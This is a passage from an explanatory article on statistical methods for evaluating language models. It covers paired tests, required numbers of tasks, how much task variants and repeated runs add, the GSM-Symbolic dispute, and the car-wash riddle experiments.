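But both models took the same test, so the standard error can come from the 30 task-by-task differences, as in the earlier 12-task example. Miller recommends this because some tasks are hard for every model, and subtracting the scores cancels much of that shared difficulty. In symbols, the variance of the difference is the variance of A's scores plus that of B's, minus twice their covariance, all divided by n. The covariance measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose the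 results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 16 tasks | 8 tasks |
| A wrong | 2 tasks | 4 tasks |

The difference is +1 on eight tasks, −1 on two and 0 on the other 20. The standard error drops to 10.1 points. The interval now runs from +0.3 to +39.7, which just excludes zero, so A seems significantly better.

That conclusion, however, depends on the normal approximation, which may be inaccurate with so few tasks. McNemar's exact test doesn't need the approximation and uses only the ten tasks on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and ten disagreements would split 8–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 11% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so A's lead could be chance.

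The exact test is conservative, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would report a difference between two equal treatments, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do so at most 5% of the time. With 30 pairs or fewer, the exact test did so less than 3% of the time in every scenario.

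Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios they tested. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of evaluation methods for medical AI, describes the mid-p version as often preferred for small and moderate samples. For the 8–2 split, it gives a p-value of 6.5%, which is still not significant.

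Software may not offer the recommended version. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing language models that uses the exact test whenever two models disagree on fewer than 25 tasks. That choice is safe but somewhat less sensitive.

### How large a difference can 30 tasks detect?

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks that a comparison needs. It depends on the test's power, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For a power of 80% and a 5% risk of a false alarm,

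n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A ÷ K_A + σ²_B ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and ω² is the variance across tasks in the gap between the two models' chances of success. Each σ² is a model's average variance between runs, and K is again the number of runs per task.

Miller's main example, with δ at 3 points, ω² at 1/9 and run-to-run variances of zero, requires 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The value of ω² is a small slip. Miller assumes that each model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes ω² 1/12 and the required number of questions about 727.

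The assumption of no variance between runs matters much more. It holds if the evaluator reads the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which works for simple multiple-choice questions but not when the model reasons at length before answering. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling one answer per question makes each σ² equal to 1/6. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes almost 3,900 questions.

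With 30 tasks and one run each, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 34 points (33 with the corrected ω²). Averaging over many runs of each task could reduce that to about 17 points. With one run each, the smallest detectable difference is 54 points for 12 tasks, 19 points for 100 tasks and 6 points for 1,000 tasks.

At 30 tasks these figures are only approximate, because Miller's formula relies on the normal distribution and an assumed spread of difficulty. The formula gives 29 pairs for detecting a 35-point difference with 80% power. Fagerland and colleagues found that, on average over their settings, the mid-p test needed 24 pairs and the exact test 27. The formula is therefore in the right range, though Fagerland and colleagues warn against planning a study from these averages because the number needed varies a great deal with the settings.

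A few dozen tasks can fail to reveal even a large difference between two models. Suppose one model solves 80% of some kind of task and another solves all of them. The perfect model will be right on every task where their results differ, but the exact test needs at least six such tasks to reach significance, and the mid-p test needs five. On 30 randomly drawn tasks, the exact test will detect the perfect model's advantage only 57% of the time, and the mid-p test 74%.

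Large tests can detect much smaller differences, but people also use them to rank many models at once. Ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons, and even if all nine were equal, one or two comparisons would be expected to look significant at the 5% level. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine older models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, the three that measured 0.8 to 1.3 points were not significant. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant, but it wasn't possible because the models' answers to individual questions weren't public.

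## Do variants of one seed task count as new tasks?

Variants of one seed task usually count for much less than new tasks. An evaluator with 18 hand-written tasks can write 20 variants of each to get 360 prompts. But if a model that solves one variant of a task nearly always solves the others, most of those prompts add little information. An error bar that treats the prompts as 360 unrelated tasks will then be far too short. Li's grammar, which turns 18 tasks into 486 prompts, raises the same problem.

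### How much a variant adds

Item scores vary because some seed tasks are harder than others and because some variants of the same task are harder than others. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between seed tasks. It is 1 if a model gets either all the variants of each task right or all of them wrong, and 0 if scores on variants of the same task are no more alike than scores on variants of different tasks.

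Suppose a model answers 80% of items correctly and ρ is 0.74. The model has a 20% chance of failing an item picked at random, but once it has failed one variant of a task, it has a 79% chance of failing another variant of that task.

With k seed tasks, m variants of each and a variance of σ² for a single item's score, the two parts contribute separately to the uncertainty:

variance of the score = ρσ² ÷ k + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ km

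which can be rearranged as

variance of the score = (σ² ÷ km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for km unrelated tasks. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from each household or village. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. For 20 variants and a ρ of 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.74, or about 15, so the 360 prompts are as informative as about 24 independent tasks. For a score of 80%, the standard error is 8.2 percentage points instead of the 2.1 that the usual formula gives.

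The table shows how many independent tasks a bank of 18 seed tasks is worth.

| Variants per seed task | Prompts | ρ = 0.035 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 90 | 79 | 35 | 23 |
| 20 | 360 | 216 | 42 | 24 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 403 | 44 | 24 |

The bank can never count as more than 18 ÷ ρ independent tasks, however many variants the evaluator writes. At a ρ of 0.74, that limit is 24.3. Adding a nineteenth seed task with 20 variants would bring the total to 25.2, above the limit for the first 18.

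Evaluators can also account for the grouping without calculating ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated from the differences between groups of related questions. If every seed task has the same number of variants, this is equivalent to averaging each task's variants and treating the 18 averages as the data. In the example, those averages would have a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the standard error is again 35 ÷ √18, or about 8.2 points.

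### How large is ρ in practice?

Whether variants of one seed task count as new tasks depends on the bank and the model, so it has to be estimated for each. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) estimates it for two well-known tests.

One was GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems generated from templates. Each template is a question with blanks for the names and numbers, so it serves as a seed task. Qiu had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates, with 64 attempts per variant. Qiu then simulated 100-question tests from the stored answers, drawing 1,000 tests for each of four designs.

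| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Every test had 100 questions, and the usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in all four designs. But with 10 templates, scores varied so much that the interval contained the model's score on the whole pool only about half the time. A 10-point gap between two models on such a test could easily be noise.

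Qiu's pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74. With that value, the formula predicts that the spread will be 2.8 times as large with 10 templates as with 100, but the actual ratio was about 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. A test with 100 templates uses a large part of a pool of 250, so its score varies less than the formula predicts. After correcting for the size of the pool, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49 and measured 3.52 on questions not used in the estimate.

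The figure of 0.74 is for success rates averaged over 16 runs of each question. With only one run per question, chance would add to the variation within templates and lower ρ.

The other test was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, the median ρ for tasks from the same project was only about 0.035. This makes sense, because two bugs in one program have much less in common than two rewordings of one arithmetic problem. But even a low ρ matters when the groups are large. Drawing 40 tasks from only two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they were about as informative as 26 randomly chosen tasks. The value of ρ also varied between systems, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073. The 0.74 is therefore not a safe value to use in calculations about another bank.

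The choice of groups also matters. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by subject and difficulty, and got a ρ of 0.40 even though the problems have no labelled common sources. Scores were unstable when tests drew from only some of these groups, but not when every test had the same mix of subjects and levels. Similarly, an author who deliberately writes six tasks in each of three families, and makes claims only about those families, can treat the mix of families as fixed. Differences between seed tasks within a family still count as uncertainty.

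### When there are too few groups

The last column of the table comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, with all their variants, instead of single answers. This is the bootstrap version of a clustered standard error, and it works well with 50 templates. With 10 templates, the interval covers the true score only 85% of the time. A bank of 18 seed tasks lies between the last two rows, so its clustered interval would probably also be somewhat too narrow.

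On SWE-bench Verified, coverage fell to 82% with four projects, 53% with two and zero with one. If all 40 tasks come from one project, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval shrinks to a point. Data from one project contain no information about how much projects differ.

Qiu estimates ρ from separate data, such as a pilot study or other systems' earlier results, and multiplies the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests and 94–95% on SWE-bench Verified. The pilot has to use different seed tasks from the ones it is checked against. In Qiu's first analysis, easier and harder versions of the same original question appeared in both the pilot and the tasks used to check it.

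### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (October 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular arithmetic test, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set, and tested 25 models.

Scores differed from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They were also usually lower than on the original questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the distribution of scores across the sets. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

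A separate experiment added a clause that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the worst-affected model lost more than 65%.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the variation between sets was no surprise. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will, by chance, get different totals on different sets of 100. The scores varied less than this predicts, probably because the 50 sets share the same templates. Each set has the same mixture of easy and hard problems, so only differences between variants of a template can change the score. The observed variance divided by the predicted variance should be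 about 1 − ρ, so ρ can be roughly estimated from the published figures. For most of the 25 models, it is between 0.2 and 0.5.

The critique also questioned whether the variants were as easy as the originals. In the paper's own example of a template, the original question involves 62 toys, but the template only allows totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make addition mistakes. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points and Llama3-8b-instruct's by less than one. Phi-3.5-mini's total drop in the study was 5.9 points, but one template is weak evidence about the other 99.

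When tested individually, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Pooling seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline. The effect of the irrelevant clauses was significant for every model.

Two of those four significant differences were probably mistakes in the original results table. The table lists the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original tasks. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score on the variants, 74.6%. In a later rerun, the plain Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original tasks and 47.7% on the variants, so the large drop had disappeared. The plain Llama3-8b, which had seemed to do better on the variants than on the original tasks, did worse on them in the rerun.

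### The reply

In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the average of the 50 sets against the score on the originals. They reported that the drop was significant for nearly all the models they checked, but acknowledged that it would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

The critics are right about the test. It treats the original score as exact, even though that score comes from one set of 100 questions and is about as uncertain as the score on any other set. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the 50 variant sets, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between sets. The 5.9-point gap is therefore less than two standard deviations. The test divides the 3.4 by the square root of 50, which makes the same gap look like 12 standard errors. By that standard, about three-quarters of the 50 sets would differ "significantly" from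 their own average.

But the reply also made a philosophical argument that doesn't depend on the test. Someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so a real reasoner's results on variants should not behave like coin tosses. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the example of a pupil who can do all the primary-school questions on an exam and none of the secondary-school ones. If the exam has equal numbers of each, the pupil scores 50% every time.

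In the terms used here, the pupil has a ρ of 1, and the models evidently do not. A single audited pair is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, meaning that it solves a problem about one person and fails the same problem about another. The claim that models score lower on variants than on originals is about rates, so it needs the statistics that are beside the point according to the reply. Inconsistency also doesn't show that the reasoning failed, since a model can make an arithmetic error. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.3% of Gemma2-9b-it's written calculations on the variants were correct, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. Arithmetic errors were therefore rare for that model, but a problem with several steps gives more than one chance to make them.

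### Later reruns

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the original 25 models. They used a statistical model in which each template had its own difficulty, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop when considered individually.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction adjusts for the false alarms that come with running 20 tests by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Only phi-2's drop, from 60% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants, remains significant after the correction. The next smallest corrected p-value is 0.25, for Phi-3.5-mini.

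The other 19 models may also have been affected. In the same results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Each model answered 5,000 variants but only 100 originals, so a drop of that size is hard to detect in any one model, and generating more variants would hardly help. The fact that almost all the models scored lower suggests that the variants were harder for them. This is weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be, because many of the models are related and all of them answered the same 100 original questions.

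Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what would remove the drop. The table gives the change in score from originals to variants, in percentage points, for the five models whose drops they tried to explain.

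| Model | Original prompt | Reworded examples | Structured examples | Python code | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | Weak arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
| gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | Learnt patterns |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | Learnt patterns |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | Trouble following a format while solving a problem |

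The explanation for phi-2 is the most convincing. Its drop was large, and it disappeared when the model only had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic. The other explanations rest mostly on a drop being significant with one prompt but not with another, which is poor evidence that the two drops differ. Gemma-2-9b's drop, for example, went from 7.9 points (p = 0.024) to 5.5 points (p = 0.112). Długosz and colleagues call the causes hypotheses. They tested no recent models and none with 30 billion parameters or more.

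*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) again tested the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, this time on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the original questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 problems, ten variants of each of the 100 templates. The error bars came from resampling templates, for the reason given above. At first, scores dropped much as they had in 2024. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 usable clauses to be irrelevant, and on the problems with those clauses, scores dropped by between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

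GPT-4o was in the 2024 study too, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Many of the clauses were probably ambiguous, since a reader could reasonably think that someone who mentions undersized fruit wants it left out. But the audit is not very reliable, because a second auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and removing every clause that might matter also removes the most tempting ones.

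### Stable scores can come from a narrow test

A program that generates tasks can produce a new test on demand, and evaluators sometimes treat similar scores on several such tests as a sign of quality. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) describes a generator of conversations about conclusions that hold by default but may have to be withdrawn. For instance, a model learns that objects of an invented kind generally have some property, and then that a particular object is an exception.

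Eight models were each given 20 separately generated draws of the easier tasks, each draw with 30 conversations of two types. The intraclass correlation was 0.949, so nearly all the variation in accuracy was between models and types of task, and very little was between draws. This is the same statistic as ρ, but with different groups. Here a high value is good, because it means another draw from the generator would give much the same scores.

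The 20 draws don't show that the tasks cover defeasible reasoning, the general name for this kind of inference. They all came from the same rules and sentence patterns, so anything the generator leaves out is missing from every draw. The draws also left out the harder tasks. In the main test, Llama-3.1-70B answered 51% of the easy default-reasoning questions correctly but only 31% of the hard ones.

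Another result depended on the order of the questions. Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the gap between a model's accuracy on evidence that supports its current answer and its accuracy on evidence against it. One Gemma 4 model showed no bias on default reasoning, with a gap of −0.7 points. When the researchers swapped the order of two questions in each turn, the gap rose to 25.9 points. No number of new draws with the questions in the original order would have revealed this.

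### What variants are good for

Variants are most useful for finding out whether an error comes from the wording or the task. If a model fails every version of a problem, including the plainest, the problem itself is probably the cause. If it solves the plain versions and fails mainly on versions with a certain kind of sentence, that sentence is the likely cause. The phi-2 result is an example, since the problems stayed the same and only the form of the answer changed.

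Variants of one seed task are poor substitutes for new tasks because they are so similar, but that similarity helps when comparing two kinds of wording. Both kinds appear on the same seed tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, as they do when two models take the same test. Suppose the 18 seed tasks each have ten plain variants and ten with a distracting sentence. If the correlation between variants of the same task (ρ) is 0.74 and the score is about 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds is about 2.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the overall score.

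This assumes that the distracting sentence has the same effect on every task. If it makes some tasks much harder and doesn't affect others, the bank can still show the sentence's effect on these 18 tasks, but estimating its average effect on similar tasks again requires more seed tasks.

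## What do repeated runs add, and what can they not replace?

Repeated runs measure a model's performance on the tasks in a bank more precisely, but give no information about tasks outside it. A score varies with the choice of tasks (task noise) and with the randomness of the model's answers (answer noise), and repeated runs average out only the answer noise.

### Two ways to spend 300 answers

Miller works out both kinds of noise for a model whose chance of solving a task ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. If the chance is x for some task, the variance of a single answer to it is x(1 − x). The average of that over all values of x is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. The variance of x itself, which produces the task noise, is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. With n tasks and K runs of each,

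standard error = √((1/12 + 1/(6K)) ÷ n)

The table gives standard errors in percentage points. The middle column is for benchmark accuracy, which has only answer noise, and the last column is for generalized accuracy, which has both kinds of noise.

| Tasks × runs | For these exact tasks | For similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 30 × 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 30 × unlimited | 0 | 5.3 |
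| 300 × 1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Thirty tasks with ten runs each and 300 tasks with one run each both take 300 answers. They are equally precise about their own tasks, but the 300 tasks are twice as precise about similar tasks. The variance from repeated answers to the same task is 1/6 ÷ 300 in both cases, while the variance from the choice of tasks shrinks only when there are more tasks. More runs of the 30 tasks could therefore lower the standard error for similar tasks from 5.8 points to 5.3 at best.

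An evaluator who treated the 300 answers to 30 tasks as 300 separate tasks would report a standard error of 2.9 points, half the true figure. This is the same mistake as counting variants as new tasks. Here a third of the total variance lies between tasks, so ρ is 1/3, the design effect for ten runs is 4, and the 300 answers give the same precision as single answers to 75 independent tasks.

The first few extra runs help most. In Miller's example, running every task twice removes a third of the variance, running it four times removes half, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds.

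Adding runs can still be a better use of the budget than adding tasks when tasks are expensive, as hand-written ones are. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is √[(answer variance ÷ task variance) × (cost of a task ÷ cost of a run)]. If answer variance is twice task variance, and writing and checking a new task costs 50 times as much as a run, the best number is √(2 × 50), or ten runs per task.

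### Lowering the temperature is no substitute

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always takes the most likely next word, so in principle it gives the same answer every time and answer noise disappears. Miller advises against using this setting to remove noise instead of doing more runs.

Suppose that the questions are true or false and that, as before, the model's chances of being right range evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 0.5 becomes 1 and every chance below 0.5 becomes 0. The answer variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With 30 tasks the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, but extra runs can no longer reduce it.

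Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly range evenly from one-third to 1, it averages 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. The score at zero would then overstate how well the model performs in ordinary use.

Real models behave much like the example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, but most of it was task noise at 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8.

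Setting the temperature to zero may not even make the answers repeatable. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran three ways of prompting a model on three tests, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied between runs about as much at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more at zero. The researchers suggest that the providers' systems may cause this, for example through how they batch requests.

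### How much do scores vary between runs?

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH500 (500). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, and say the variation is worst on the two short tests.

The upper figure is probably not a standard deviation. If answers to different problems vary independently, chance can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points on a 30-problem test. The paper's main results, from ten runs per model, look more plausible. For the ten models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B family, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3.3 and 7.7 points. On MATH500, with only three runs per model, they are between 0.1 and 1.9 points.

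Variation of this size can easily look like progress. The developers of the three OpenRS models had reported that further training the DeepSeek model raised its scores on several tests by 10 to 15 points. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement, and they recommend at least ten runs for any test this small. Ten is a sensible number, but there is no threshold at ten because answer noise falls steadily as runs are added.

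The same results show that repeated runs can't replace new problems. LIMR, which was made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from 20.7% for the original model. Counting only answer noise, the standard error of that ten-point gain is about 1.6 points, so the gain on those 30 problems is real. More runs of the 2024 test would only have confirmed it, but on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, LIMR averaged 7.8% and the original 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older test rather than mathematics in general.

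Potatmitis and colleagues repeated each of their experiments 30 times and also found that a single run can rank systems wrongly. They compared ten strategies for using the same model, such as searching through several lines of reasoning. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. If run scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing the averages of ten runs of each strategy would raise that to about 99%.

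Evaluators can measure answer noise with few runs if they keep the result for every question. In Wang's example, a model takes a 100-question test five times and has an even chance of answering each question correctly. One could calculate the variance of the five total scores, or the variance of the five answers to each question, averaged over the questions. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the first estimate is typically off by about 70% and the second by about 3%. This is one reason not to read much into the standard deviations from three runs of MATH500.

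### Why runs help more when comparing two models

Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. When two models took the same questions, answer noise was usually larger than task noise, so averaging over runs made the comparison much more sensitive. This result seems to contradict the first table, where extra runs soon stopped helping.

The difference comes from the pairing, which shrinks the task noise by cancelling shared difficulty. Answer noise doesn't cancel, because the two models' random choices are independent, so their answer variances add up. With Miller's evenly spread chances, the answer part for two models is 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3. The task part is 1/12 if the models' chances have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, and only 1/60 if the correlation is 0.9. The standard errors of the difference, in points, are then:

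| Tasks × runs | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 30 × 10 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 30 × unlimited | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 300 × 1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

When comparing two very similar models, ten runs of 30 tasks are nearly as good as one run of 300 tasks. Two versions of one model are an extreme case. Wang used the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified to follow two training runs that started from the same model, and found that the task noise in the difference between their scores was only about a sixth as large as the answer noise.

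The gains are also large on HumanEval, the coding test with 164 questions. With separate error bars and one answer per question, two typical models scoring around 50% have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

In ReasonBENCH, Potatmitis and colleagues attribute only about 1% of the variation in item scores to repeats, which also appears to conflict with Wang's results. But that 1% covers only differences between whole runs, and random successes and failures on separate questions mostly cancel within a run. Most of the answer noise is probably in the quarter of the variation that they could not explain by the test, the system, the item or any other factor they recorded.

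Averaging therefore makes a paired comparison more precise without widening the range of tasks it applies to. If the 30 tasks are all arithmetic problems with a misleading sentence, even a very precise difference applies only to problems of that kind. Wang also does not correct for related questions, so the task noise will be larger than these estimates on tests made of variants or other groups of related questions.

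Some published error bars include only the answer noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 computing tasks, for calculating its confidence intervals this way. Such an interval is correct for the exact tasks in the test, but readers will usually take it to describe the model's skill at that kind of work.

Enough runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With enough runs, that difference will be significant. But if we score the majority of many answers to each question, both models will get close to 100%. Whether the one-point gap matters depends on whether people will use the model's first answer or combine several.

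### The car-wash question: one task, many runs

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. The post spread quickly, and a Hacker News discussion of it drew 943 comments. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes some social media users who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent, which is a very broad conclusion to draw from one question.

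Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to models. Opper asked each of 53 models once and then ten more times. Eleven said "drive" the first time, but only five did so on all ten later runs, and 33 never did. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong on all ten later runs, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right on six of the ten. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said "drive".

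Repeated runs were worth doing here because they separated models that answered reliably from models that had been lucky. But ten runs are still not many. By the formula for clean records, a model that answered correctly all ten times could still fail this question up to 26% of the time.

The most effective instruction Jo added to the question was STAR, a formula from job-interview training that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another condition gave the model facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway. The table adds Wilson intervals to Jo's results.

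| Instructions | "Drive" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

The runs also gave a clue about why STAR worked. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures, it had described the task in terms of the person.

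Jo attributes 10 points on top of STAR to the facts and another 5 to the background material. The three success rates are too close together to support this. The last 5 points come from a single answer, and even 17 and 20 successes out of 20 do not differ significantly (p = 0.23).

### What the p-value is about

The STAR prompt succeeded in 85% of runs and the prompt with facts about the user in 30%, a significant difference (p = 0.001). If both prompts gave this model the same chance of saying "drive", a split at least this uneven would happen about once in a thousand experiments. So the two prompts almost certainly have different success rates on this question, with this model and these settings.

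Jo concludes more broadly that how a model processes information matters more than how much it receives. The p-value doesn't bear on that claim, because all 40 answers are Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to a single riddle. Testing the claim would take many questions, each asked with both kinds of instruction, and treating the question as the unit of analysis. Even if STAR did better on every question, the exact test would need at least six questions to reach significance. The wording of the instructions is also a sample of one, since there are many ways to ask for structured reasoning and many facts one could provide.

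More runs would not have corrected a scoring mistake either. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every answer that discussed both as ambiguous, so it gave every condition 0%. A larger experiment with the same program would also have given 0%, with a smaller margin of error.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up study from March, showed how narrow the result was. Jo tested the STAR instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, in a prompt of about ten lines, the model answered correctly in 20 of 20 runs and then in 100 of 100. When Jo added them to the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, which is more than 60 lines long, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

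The 100 correct answers rule out a failure rate above about 3% for the short prompt, but they did not show that the same reasoning instructions would fail completely in a longer one. Jo withdrew the suggestion that the first experiment had validated the product's design, and wrote that the estimated contribution of each part does not generalise to complex prompts.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In one trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained correctly that the car had to be there. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Jo did not test the long prompt without those instructions, so the cause could be something in the other 50 lines.

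### How do newer models answer?

Recent models still give different answers to the car wash question. In Opper's later, undated poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models ten times on each of 142 everyday questions with an unstated condition. The models were right 84% of the time overall, but only 61.5% when the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of those questions right. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, on the larger set of traps that Wu and colleagues selected for difficulty.

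Results on the car-wash question are a poor guide to results on the wider set. Kimi K2.5 answered "drive" in only five of Opper's ten runs, yet it had the highest score of the 14 models on the 142 questions, 93.5%. Results also depend on how the question is asked. GPT-OSS-120B was right in one of Opper's ten runs, but Li and colleagues found that it gave "drive" the higher probability for all six of their wordings. They used a distance of 100 metres instead of 50 and measured the probabilities without letting the model reason first.

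A model can also give the right answer, "drive", for the wrong reason. If it always recommends driving, it will pass any number of runs of the car-wash question but fail when the user only wants to buy a gift card there, which doesn't require the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions, with the hidden condition present in one version and absent in the other. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Opper's test, made the right choice essentially every time when the condition was present. When it was absent, the model still acted as if it applied in 18% of runs, compared with about 10% for people.

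That experiment used seven runs of each question and calculated its margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, as Qiu did with templates.

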